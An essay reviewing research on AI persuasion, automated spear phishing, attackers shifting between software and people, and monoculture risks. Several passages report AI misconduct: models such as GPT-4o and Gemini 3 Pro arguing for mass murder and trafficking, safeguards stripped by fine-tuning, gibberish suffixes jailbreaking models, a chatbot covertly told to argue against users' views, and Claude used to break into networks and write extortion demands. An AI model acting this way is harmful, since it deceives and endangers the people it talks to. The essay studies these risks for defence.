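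Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also found effects on petition signing in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In the second of their two experiments, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for winning signatures. Instructing the AI to use information about the issue was among the best of eight approaches for changing opinions, but the worst for winning signatures. Combining all the techniques, including asking for small commitments first and planning exactly when to act, won the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

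A defence based on checking facts might weaken an attempt to change someone's view of immigration but do very little for a person who already agrees with a cause and only needs a push to act. That second person is closer to a typical fraud victim, who already wants to help a grandchild or pay a supplier.

The result closest to fraud comes from Gausen's (2025) talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. Her team at the AI Security Institute had 16,000 people play games that rewarded them for keeping a secret from any AI partner. The AI systems were better than humans at getting the secret out of players. But a game, a signature and a pound are all low stakes, and people may be harder to persuade when their savings are at risk.

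### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from their first three experiments rate the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. The follow-up was not part of the registered plan, but its results are consistent with the earlier study, in which about 40% of the effect remained after one month.

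So most of the change in belief fades within a year. The comparison with software leaves this out, since a compromised server does not return to its old state on its own. Fading offers less protection against attacks that need the change to last only briefly. A fraudster needs the victim to be convinced only until the money is sent, and an election campaign can time its conversations for the last week. An attacker could also keep coming back, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

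### Getting the conversation

The participants in these experiments volunteered to spend a median of 14 minutes in a text chat with a partner they hadn't chosen, and were paid about £12 an hour. Outside a survey, an attacker would have to get people to chat for that long some other way. If one person in a hundred agreed, the average opinion in the population would move by only 0.13 points. An AI twice as persuasive would double that shift, while reaching one person in ten would multiply it by ten. Reach may therefore matter more than skill for mass persuasion.

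The best test of this is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it, first for four weeks to get used to it and then for eight more. For some voters, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the voter's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used the ordinary chatbot throughout and had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

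Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.49. The researchers estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by 1, though the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers added economic news and suggested topics when they saw how few openings there were, but 40% of the targets never encountered the subject. Even for people who did get the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is less persuasive than a conversation about the subject itself. People in the hidden group also rated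 the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This result is reassuring about one threat, a company quietly biasing a popular assistant. The two models behind the chatbot, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, can still be persuasive, since both strongly moved opinions on basic income in a separate one-conversation test. The result also provides little evidence about fraud, where the attacker opens the conversation and chooses the subject.

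Shopping is another case where the attacker doesn't have to solve the hardest problem, getting people to listen, because customers come to the assistant wanting a recommendation. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each chose a book. If they had picked at random, they would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time. They actually chose one 22% to 61% of the time, depending on how the experiment promoted the sponsored books.

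### Voice, personal data and long relationships

There is little evidence so far on whether AI becomes far more persuasive, as many people expect, once it talks aloud, knows its listener and has months to work. Most of the existing evidence shows no dramatic increase.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested how spoken conversation with an AI affected people's opinions on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most of the 616 participants, all in Britain, discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. When instructed to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, the model moved opinions towards that view by about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. When given the opposite instruction, it moved them about 0.4 points the other way. With no instruction to take a side, it still moved them about 0.4 points towards "not far enough". None of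 the instructions told it to persuade. Listeners found the model about equally persuasive in all three cases, so their impressions were a poor guide to how far their opinions had moved. The experiment covered one topic and one model, which has since been retired. It had no text version for comparison, so it can't show whether voice makes a model more persuasive.

Personal data seems to make AI's political arguments only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the listener in three ways, and the average gain was 0.43 points. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which messages matched to the reader's personality beat generic ones, and in which GPT-4 outdid human debaters once it had its opponent's demographic details. Perhaps tailoring matters more for products than for policies, but the studies differ in too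 many ways to tell.

Time has clearer effects, though on attachment rather than belief. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships every day for five days. As the days passed, participants felt closer to the AI and more willing to take its advice, whether or not it had information about them. At the first session, those with a personalised version were less willing to take its advice than those without one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran month-long trials with 3,534 people. Daily users of models built to seek friendship found them less engaging over the weeks but grew sadder about parting from them.

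Neither trial tested whether the attachment made anyone easier to persuade, which is the question Ana's case raises. The nearest evidence comes from the chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, where hidden persuasion worked somewhat better on people who had come to trust the chatbot, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Whether models agree to argue for harm

Because people can't be patched the way software can, one defence is for a company to change the AI model that does the persuading. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests whether models will argue for harmful positions at all. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to 100 that almost anyone would find abhorrent, such as calls for mass murder or human trafficking. A second model played a user who disagreed,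 and a third judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. The third model's verdicts matched those of human judges 84% of the time.

The most useful finding was that GPT-4o refused every request for direct help with the 100 abhorrent acts but, when asked to persuade someone else to commit them, tried in 59 cases. Its makers had apparently trained it to refuse requests for direct help and overlooked requests for persuasion.

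Six months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap had nearly closed at OpenAI and Anthropic but widened at Google. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the abhorrent statements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for almost all of them, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had done so only 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one.

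The safeguard is feasible, but a new release can undo it, and users can't prevent that. These results are for models from late 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. The safeguard is also easy to remove deliberately. In the 2025 tests, Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's customisation service, and it then argued for at least 93% of the statements in every harmful category.

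Even a perfect refusal rate would leave most of the problem unsolved. Every model argued for the harmless statements, as it should, and most argued for nearly all the politically controversial ones. A message that talks someone into a bad investment or a false view of a politician looks much like ordinary advocacy. Refusals can keep a casual user from producing terrorist propaganda with a mainstream product, but a determined attacker can train a small open model instead.

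### Attack measured without defence

These experiments allow a rough estimate of what persuasion costs an attacker, which is one side of the offence-defence balance. Hackenburg and colleagues paid canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. An AI probably costs a few pence for the same conversation, and it is more effective. Skilled persuasion has therefore become hundreds of times cheaper, at least for anyone who can get people to sit through the conversation.

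The experiments don't measure how much effort it takes to defend people against AI persuasion. Participants had no warning, nobody arguing the other side, no assistant to check the claims and nothing to lose by being wrong. A 13-point effect under those conditions could mean that attackers have a large advantage, but it is also compatible with a simple warning cancelling most of the effect. The samples are also narrow. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly tested persuasion about public policy on people in the United States and Britain.

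Defenders can use the same tool, as the studies on conspiracy theories showed. A review of nine such trials, cited by Velez and colleagues, found an average drop in belief of 0.45 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the effect of their own open conversation about basic income. But defenders, like attackers, first have to get people to talk. This is harder for defenders because they can't settle for whoever answers. They have to reach the particular people who have been deceived, many of whom see no reason to talk.

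## Whether attackers moved from software to people

People in computer security often say that attackers turned to deceiving users because software had become too hard to break. If that is true, each improvement in software security leads more attackers to target people's judgement instead, and AI that repairs software quickly would add to this shift.

The displacement claim is that breaking software became more expensive, so attackers who would otherwise have done it deceived the software's users instead. People often support this with evidence for a weaker claim. Human error is common in breaches, but it would be common even if no attacker had ever changed methods. Deception is growing by some measures, but that could be because there are more fraudsters or because more people keep their money online.

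### Cost per success

An attacker who only wants to get into a company's network can take whichever route costs less per success, meaning the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of working. With made-up numbers:

- Breaking the software costs $100 per attempt and works one time in five, so a success costs $500.
- Deceiving an employee costs $50 per attempt and works one time in 20, so a success costs $1,000.

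In this example, every attacker initially targets software, where a success costs $500. If better patching raises that cost to $900, software is still cheaper to attack than people, whom it costs $1,000 to deceive. If patching raises the cost to $5,000, deception becomes cheaper, and each attacker's response depends on the expected gain. An attacker who expects to gain $3,000 from a company switches to deception. One who expects $700 gives up, because deception would lose $300 each time. So if 60 out of 100 companies are worth $3,000 and 40 are worth $700, better patching shifts 60 attacks to deception and prevents 40.

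When defenders harden one route, attackers can switch to the next cheapest, so the cost of an attack rises no higher than the cost of that route. Attacks may still become rarer, because the same budget pays for fewer of them. An attacker with $10,000 can afford 20 successes at $500 each but only 10 at $1,000.

Real attackers can't always switch from attacking software to deceiving people, since a person who is good at finding software flaws may be bad at deceiving someone over the telephone. But they can buy access they can't gain themselves. According to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the American telecoms company, criminal brokers typically sell access to a company through an ordinary account for about $700, and through an administrator's account for about $1,300.

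### The decline of automatic infection

The best evidence that attackers moved from software to people comes from web browsers. In the early 2010s, opening the wrong web page could be enough to infect a computer. Criminals rented out exploit kits, programs that checked each visitor's browser for known vulnerabilities and used any they found to install malicious software. Browsers then began to update themselves, confined pages to sandboxes and dropped the Java and Flash add-ons that the kits had relied on. The kits became rare, and criminals relied more on attachments and fake updates that the victim had to open. But arrests also played a part. Angler, a leading kit, disappeared in June 2016 after Russian police arrested a gang connected with it.

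Web pages can no longer easily run a program on a visitor's computer, so a recent trick called ClickFix gets the visitor to run it instead. The attacker's page shows a fake test for proving that one is human, which tells the visitor to open a command window and paste in a line of text that installs malicious software. ClickFix made up about 2.7% of the attacks blocked at the browser in Verizon's data, far behind fake login pages and malicious downloads.

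### What the breach reports count

For attacks on organisations, Verizon's series gives a very different picture. It covers breaches, in which someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. The 2022 figures below come from SecuritySenses' *Why Hackers Love Credentials* (2023) and Security Magazine, and the 2024 figures from Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024), Help Net Security's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) and Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024). Phishing means sending messages that pose as legitimate, and credentials are mostly passwords.

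| Report | Began with stolen credentials | Began with phishing | Began with an exploited flaw | Involved a "human element" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | nearly 50% | 19% | 8% | 82% (old definition) |
| 2024 | nearly 38% | under 19% | 14% | 68% (76% on the old definition) |
| 2025 | 22% | 16% | 20% | 60% |
| 2026 | 13% (16% on the old method) | 16% | 31% | 62% |

The common claim that people cause most breaches comes from the last column, which covers much more than deception. In 2022 it included stolen credentials, phishing, misuse by insiders and mistakes. SANS, a security training organisation, gives the example of an administrator who accidentally makes sensitive data public. Verizon removed malicious insiders in 2024 because, it said, awareness training would not stop them, so the fall from 82% to 62% is partly due to the change in definition. Deception and pressure, which Verizon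 calls social actions, played a part in only 21% of breaches in the 2026 report.

Stolen credentials are hard to classify as attacks on software or on people. A password can come from phishing, malicious software or an earlier breach, and Verizon often doesn't know which. If we count every stolen password as deception, then deception started nearly 70% of breaches in the 2022 report and 35% in the 2026 report. The 35% includes the 6% that began with *pretexting*, in which the attacker builds trust through an invented story, often by telephone. Verizon first listed pretexting as a separate route in 2026, which is why the figure for credentials has two versions.

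So in these years attackers moved towards software. The series may exaggerate this shift, because the mix of breaches changed. The 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches, about twice as many as the 2024 report, and Verizon had begun collecting data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns. A single product, the file-transfer program MOVEit, accounted for much of the rise in exploited flaws in 2024. Still, the distortion would have to be very large to hide a shift towards deception.

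The displacement claim also depends on software having become harder to break, which is doubtful for company networks. Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. Browsers that update themselves have clearly become harder to attack, but it is not clear that companies' neglected remote-access servers have.

### Money lost to fraud

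Verizon's data leave out most fraud against individuals. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, recorded about 467,000 complaints and $3.5 billion in losses in 2019, and about 860,000 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. The average loss per complaint rose from about $7,500 to $19,000. Phishing complaints rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to a peak of 324,000 in 2021, then fell to 193,000 in 2024.

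These figures support the claim that deception is growing, at least in money lost, though complaint totals also depend on how many victims come forward. They give little support to displacement, because the largest losses in 2024 came from investment fraud, and people who sell fake cryptocurrency were probably never going to break into servers. *Business email compromise*, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, is the closest to a target that both kinds of attacker would share. DomainTools, a security company, cites FBI data that put the median transaction at about $50,000. In the model above, that amount would justify attacking either software or people, and deception has the advantage that the victim makes the transfer.

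### Fully automated spear phishing

AI could send attackers towards people without any change in software, by making deception cheaper. The best measurement comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). Spear phishing is phishing written for a particular person. The researchers, who included Schneier, recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25:

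- The control group received a message adapted from ordinary spam, and 12% clicked the link.
- A second group received an email written by human experts, which appeared to come from an eminent researcher offering a place on a project, and 54% clicked.
- For a third group, an AI system searched the web for each person, built a profile and wrote the email with no human help, and 54% clicked.
- For the last group, humans could correct the AI's work, and 56% clicked.

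The AI's profiles were accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases. Researching and writing one email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated system cost about four cents per email.

The AI and expert emails got equal click rates, but the true rates may differ. With groups this small, the AI's true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. A formatting error also expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of those recipients clicked, compared with about 38% of the other 13. It is unclear why. All the participants had told the researchers their affiliation and field and were expecting email. By comparison, the median click rate is 1.4% in Verizon's data on simulated phishing emails, which companies mostly send to test their own staff.

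Heiding and colleagues also modelled an attacker's profits, and their numbers can replace the made-up ones above. An email takes *t* hours of work at a wage of *w* and has fixed costs of *C*. The recipient clicks with probability *p*, and a click leads to a payment with probability *q*. So:

cost per success = (*w* × *t* + *C*) / (*p* × *q*)

The table uses their middle estimate of 2.35% for *q* and two average hourly wages, $2.25 globally and $34.55 in the US.

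| Method | Minutes per email | Cost per success, global wage | Cost per success, US wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 15 | $212 | $3,200 |
| Human experts | 30 | $89 | $1,357 |
| AI alone | 1 | $7 | $50 |

A successful fraud brings in $136 in their model. Adapted spam therefore loses money at both wages, expert phishing makes money only at the low wage, and automated phishing makes money at both. The estimate of *q* is the weakest part of the model because nobody has good data on it. The researchers instead used the rate at which visitors to legitimate online businesses become customers. The value of *q* doesn't affect the comparison between methods, because it cancels out. Each success costs 13 to 27 times as much with experts as with AI. The AI cost excludes about $16,000 of labour to build the system, which an attacker would recover after roughly 10,000 targets.

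AI was also good at detecting these emails, though this depended heavily on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails, including every AI-written one, and none of 18 legitimate emails. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment. Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to show that a filter rarely flags legitimate emails by mistake. A filter that wrongly flags about 15% of them, enough to make an inbox unusable, could still make no mistakes in a sample of 18.

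Screening cost between $3 and $9 per thousand emails, or less than a cent each. An extra phishing email therefore costs less to screen than to send, so the offence-defence balance is well below 1, at least until attackers learn to write emails that get past the filter. The defender also has to screen all the legitimate email, but that cost doesn't depend on the number of attacks.

### Whether AI makes software the easier target again

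Breaking software is getting easier too. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue that AI can give average criminals the rare skill of finding and exploiting flaws. In one of their examples, an attacker used Anthropic's Claude for both the technical work and the persuasion, having it break into networks, choose what to steal, decide how much to demand and write the extortion emails.

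The finding that 31% of breaches began with exploited software flaws is not enough to show whether attackers moved from software to people. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) points out that the data end in October 2025, before the latest AI models. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI.

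Verizon also examined 793 attackers whom Anthropic had caught misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques they sought help with for getting into systems, 44% were forms of phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Yet phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, though it might be against individuals, whom the data don't cover. This is compatible with Heiding and colleagues' result, because an email that people would click on must also get past a company's filters, and the click must lead to something useful to the attacker.

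The clearest numbers on how much easier software flaws have become to find come from people who weren't attacking anyone, so they are better evidence about searching than about attacks. According to Schneier on Security, the AI company XBOW reached the top of a US ranking of flaw-finders in the summer of 2025 after submitting more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months. In a US government contest that August, seven teams' AI systems found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time.

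The attackers Anthropic caught mostly wanted help with familiar methods. The typical technique they asked about already appeared in 55 known malicious programs or tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques appeared in one or none. Verizon concludes that AI has so far mainly automated and scaled up attacks that defenders already know how to detect. But defenders also have more flaws to patch. In 2025 the typical organisation had 16 from the US government's list, up from 11 the year before.

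None of this shows that attackers have stopped targeting people. In the model, whether attackers move toward software or people depends on which route's cost falls faster. If AI cuts the cost of a successful attack from $5,000 to $500 through software and from $1,000 to $50 through deception, deception is still the better choice. Both kinds of attack can also increase at once, because companies worth only $700, which attackers had given up on, become worth attacking again.

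### Attackers who want a belief

Someone who wants a password or a payment can often choose between attacking software and deceiving people, but someone who wants voters to distrust an election usually has much less choice, because exploiting a flaw in a laptop won't change its owner's opinion. Breaking in can still help. In 2016, hackers used a phishing email to get into the account of John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and WikiLeaks published his emails before the election. But the leak still depended on persuading people. More secure software would therefore push few propagandists towards persuasion, since most of them depend on it already. Cheaper persuasion is much more likely to increase the number of propagandists.

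Fraud also gives defenders a chance to step in after someone has been deceived. In Heiding and colleagues' middle estimate, about 98% of clicks lead to no payment, and a bank or an employer can try to block the remaining payments, as a second approval might have done at Arup. If the attacker only wants to change what someone believes, there may be no later step to block. There may also be no record, because people don't file complaints about beliefs they are happy with. Attackers could therefore shift heavily towards targeting beliefs without changing any statistic in this section.

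The cost model is more useful for choosing which channels to defend. In Verizon's 2026 data, 41% of social engineering breaches involved something other than email alone, and simulated attacks by phone call or text message succeeded about 2% of the time, compared with 1.4% by email. Only 35 of the simulations used phones, so the difference is uncertain, but we would expect it if companies had hardened email and neglected phones. Similarly, a social network that removes fake accounts may end an influence campaign or may push it into private chat groups, depending on how much money and effort it takes to reach people there.

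A government running such a campaign may not need to profit from it, so higher costs are unlikely to make it give up, though they can reduce the number of people it reaches on a fixed budget. About a quarter of the espionage incidents in Verizon's data involved social engineering, typically through long contact with the target, such as discussions of a fake job offer. Until recently, that much attention made sense only for people with valuable secrets. With AI holding the conversations, a government could afford to give ordinary voters the same attention.

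## Shared weaknesses across people and across machines

A government that wants to persuade millions of voters can test its approach on a few hundred first. The more alike people are, the more it learns from the test. In computer security, a *monoculture* is a population of systems so alike that one exploit works on all of them. The word comes from farming. Ireland depended on one variety of potato in the 1840s, and a single disease ruined the crop.

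### The dispute over Windows

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the idea to Microsoft Windows, which by one count had 94% of the US consumer market. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The Nimda and Slammer worms could spread with little guesswork because nearly all machines had the same flaws, and each infected computer attacked others. Spare computers protect an organisation against random faults, such as a broken disk, but a worm that stops one computer will also stop an identical spare. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to end their dependence on a single operating system.

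Daniel Geer said he lost his job because of the report. His employer, @Stake, was a security company that did business with Microsoft. Both companies denied that Microsoft was involved, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*.

Critics mostly objected to the expense and extra work of using different systems. Dave Aucsmith, replying to Geer in *Monoculture* (2003), pointed out that an airline standardises its aircraft to make them cheaper to buy and maintain, even though a design fault could then ground more of its fleet. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) added that a company with two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both.

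Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later accepted much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with identical copies of Windows still have different firewalls and antivirus programs. He also thought that two operating systems gave little more protection than one, whereas South American potato farmers are protected by growing hundreds of varieties. A mixed network may even be easier to break into, because the attacker can choose its weakest part.

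### Ten gatekeepers

Whether a mixed network is safer depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose ten gatekeepers check every message, and each wrongly accepts a fraudulent one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten accept the same fraudulent message with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion attempts. If their mistakes all come from one shared flaw, all ten accept it once in ten attempts.

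| Gatekeepers who fail | Independent mistakes | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 90% |
| One | 39% | 0% |
| Two to nine | 26% | 0% |
| All ten | 0.00000001% | 10% |

Ten gatekeepers that each have a 10% failure rate produce one failure per attempt on average, whether or not their mistakes coincide. If each failure costs $1,000, the average loss is $1,000 per attempt either way. But if their mistakes are independent, the loss exceeds $5,000 only about once in 7,000 attempts, while if a shared flaw makes them all fail together, it reaches $10,000 once in ten.

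An insurer with large reserves might care only about the average. The worst case matters more when the harm depends on many people failing at once, as in a bank run or an election, or when a payment needs everyone's approval. If the attacker needs only one gatekeeper to fail, a shared flaw is safer than independent ones, because at least one gatekeeper fails in 10% of attempts instead of 65%. This is Schneier's point about the weakest part of a network.

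Even a small shared flaw makes it much more likely that all the gatekeepers fail together. If 0.1 percentage points of each gatekeeper's 10% failure rate come from a shared flaw and the rest is independent, all ten fail about once in a thousand attempts, which is ten million times as often as with no shared flaw. Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If the whole 10% is shared, an attacker with ten different lures, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of hitting the flaw, has a 65% chance of getting at least one past all ten gatekeepers.

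### What diversity did for software

Different programs mostly have different flaws. *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) compared vulnerabilities published from 1994 to 2011 in 11 operating systems. Windows 2000 had 495 and Windows 2003 had 560, with 265 in common. Windows 2003 and Debian, a version of Linux, shared only one. Using two systems therefore helps much more if they come from different families.

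In *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Han, Gao and Deng examined 6,340 vulnerabilities published in 2007 and found only 29 shared by rival programs that do the same job. But when rival programs did share a flaw, the same attack code often worked on them. This was true of 14 of the 20 shared flaws for which the researchers could find all the attack code. Versions of one program for different operating systems usually had the same flaw, but in most cases each version needed its own attack code. These figures count known flaws, so they can't show how many real attacks diversity would have stopped.

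Software makers found an easier way to add diversity. Windows Vista loaded parts of the operating system at random places in memory, so an exploit written for a fixed place would usually fail. Geer claimed "total vindication" when Microsoft announced such a feature in 2006, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*. The US Air Force later planned to give all its desktop computers the same software. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), the report of a workshop on that plan, recommended going ahead, because experts can set up one configuration very carefully. It also recommended then randomising the software underneath. Randomisation makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out, and a failed attack often crashes the program.

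Monoculture also makes repair easier. About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. Researchers working with AI built exploits for two PHP flaws that were more than a decade old. The foundation that maintains PHP got fixes to the biggest hosting companies before releasing them publicly on 21 October 2026. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits this coordination with preventing an initial wave of mass break-ins, though many servers remained unpatched. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the public release. An attacker can likewise exploit a weakness that many people share, but no organization can send all of those people a fix.

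### How alike people are as targets

People's brains are built and work in much the same way, so a technique that deceives one person may deceive most others. This could mean any of three things:

- **Shared biases:** people in most populations tend to make the same errors of judgement.
- **Shared responses:** one message moves different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts.
- **A universal message:** one message works on nearly every individual.

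People would be a complete monoculture only if a single message worked on everyone. There is good evidence that people share biases. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 on average, but 80% took the certain gain. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred the gamble. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 questions in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the results held up, though some were weaker. But even in the original experiment, one person in five chose the gamble over the certain gain, so a fraudster who relied on this bias would fail with many people.

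Experience can also weaken a bias. The economist John List gave visitors to a sports-memorabilia show one of two objects at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an object made no difference, about half should have swapped. Only about a quarter of ordinary visitors did, compared with nearly half of professional dealers. Such experience may not help in other settings, so a dealer who trades cards sensibly might still be fooled by someone posing as a supplier.

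The evidence for shared responses is also fairly good. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI out-persuaded humans in nearly all the subgroups tested. Frantzi and colleagues found that a voice model arguing that feminism had not gone far enough moved even people who initially disagreed. But similar averages can hide large differences between individuals. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest did not move. An attacker who needs to persuade nearly everyone would succeed only in the first case.

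In some experiments, people differed in how easily chatbots persuaded them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with extreme views became more entrenched. This finding is tentative because it comes from reading the conversations. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they believe it is politically biased.

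Personalisation is a rough test of how much differences between people matter. If people needed very different arguments, a model with information about its listener should be much more persuasive than one without it. The very small gain in the political experiments suggests that a generic argument works almost as well, or that the models used the information poorly. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. In a conversation, a model can answer a particular person's objections, though a conversation is also longer and holds attention better.

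So a method of persuasion may work on most people even if no single message does. Similarly, the programs in Han and colleagues' study had the same flaw on several operating systems but needed different attack code on each. As with spear phishing, AI makes it easy to write a new version of the message for every target. But no method in these experiments came close to working on everyone, since even the most persuasive AI won over only about half of a proposal's initial opponents.

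### Images that fool machines and people

Machine vision has something close to a universal exploit. An *adversarial example* is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that cause a recognition program to mislabel it. Researchers have found single patterns that cause mislabeling when added to most images, and a pattern made for one program often fools others. If human vision had flaws like these, an attacker could influence people with pictures that looked ordinary.

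In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people images altered to fool several vision programs, each for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong label. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph, one changed so that programs would label it a cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. People picked the "cat" copy more often than chance, even when the changes were very small. They had to choose one, so the result shows that the changes slightly biased their answers, not that anyone saw a cat. Also in 2023, Guy Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers much more strongly with larger but still modest alterations.

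Optical illusions are a more familiar example of a shared flaw in perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal after the viewer measures them, but the viewer believes the measurement, so the illusion has no lasting effect on their beliefs.

Language models have a comparable weakness with text. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found near-gibberish strings that, when added to a harmful request, made several companies' models answer it. Nobody has found a string that does this to people. A message generally has to mean something to its reader to persuade them, and its meaning depends partly on what they already know.

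### Many people, few models

People who differ can still pick up the same error from a shared source. More than a billion people use language models, most often for writing, editing and generating ideas, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). Suppose a million people judge a policy on a 100-point scale, and each is typically wrong by 10 points in a random direction. Their errors mostly cancel, leaving the average wrong by about 0.01 points (10 divided by the square root of a million). If they all consult a model that adds 1 point to each judgement, the average is wrong by about 1 point, a hundred times as much, though hardly anyone would notice the change in their own view.

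*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether different models influence people in the same way. In the study, 4,088 Americans either discussed policies with one of six models from different companies or chatted about travel as a control. Nobody told the models to persuade. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and the researchers found no statistically significant overall difference between the models' effects on any of the 12 topics.

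This similarity may be harmless or even good. The opinion changes resembled those in earlier *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue before answering again. If six models all give people the same good information, people will change their minds in similar ways without anyone manipulating them. The conversations also didn't make people agree more, since the spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points on a 0–10 scale, though not clearly more than in the control group. A single ten-minute conversation can't show the effects of relying on the same models for years.

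The evidence of convergence is stronger for writing, though mainly for style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing simpler and more uniform while its core content stayed the same. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that code submitted to Kaggle, a site that runs data-science contests, had become more alike in its wording but not in its approaches to the problems.

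Ideas may converge in some settings. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. It compares people with a model working alone, so it doesn't show what happens when students write with a model's help. The randomised trials in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* are more worrying, because AI help changed the views people expressed as well as their style. People may not hold those views afterwards, but their readers will still encounter them.

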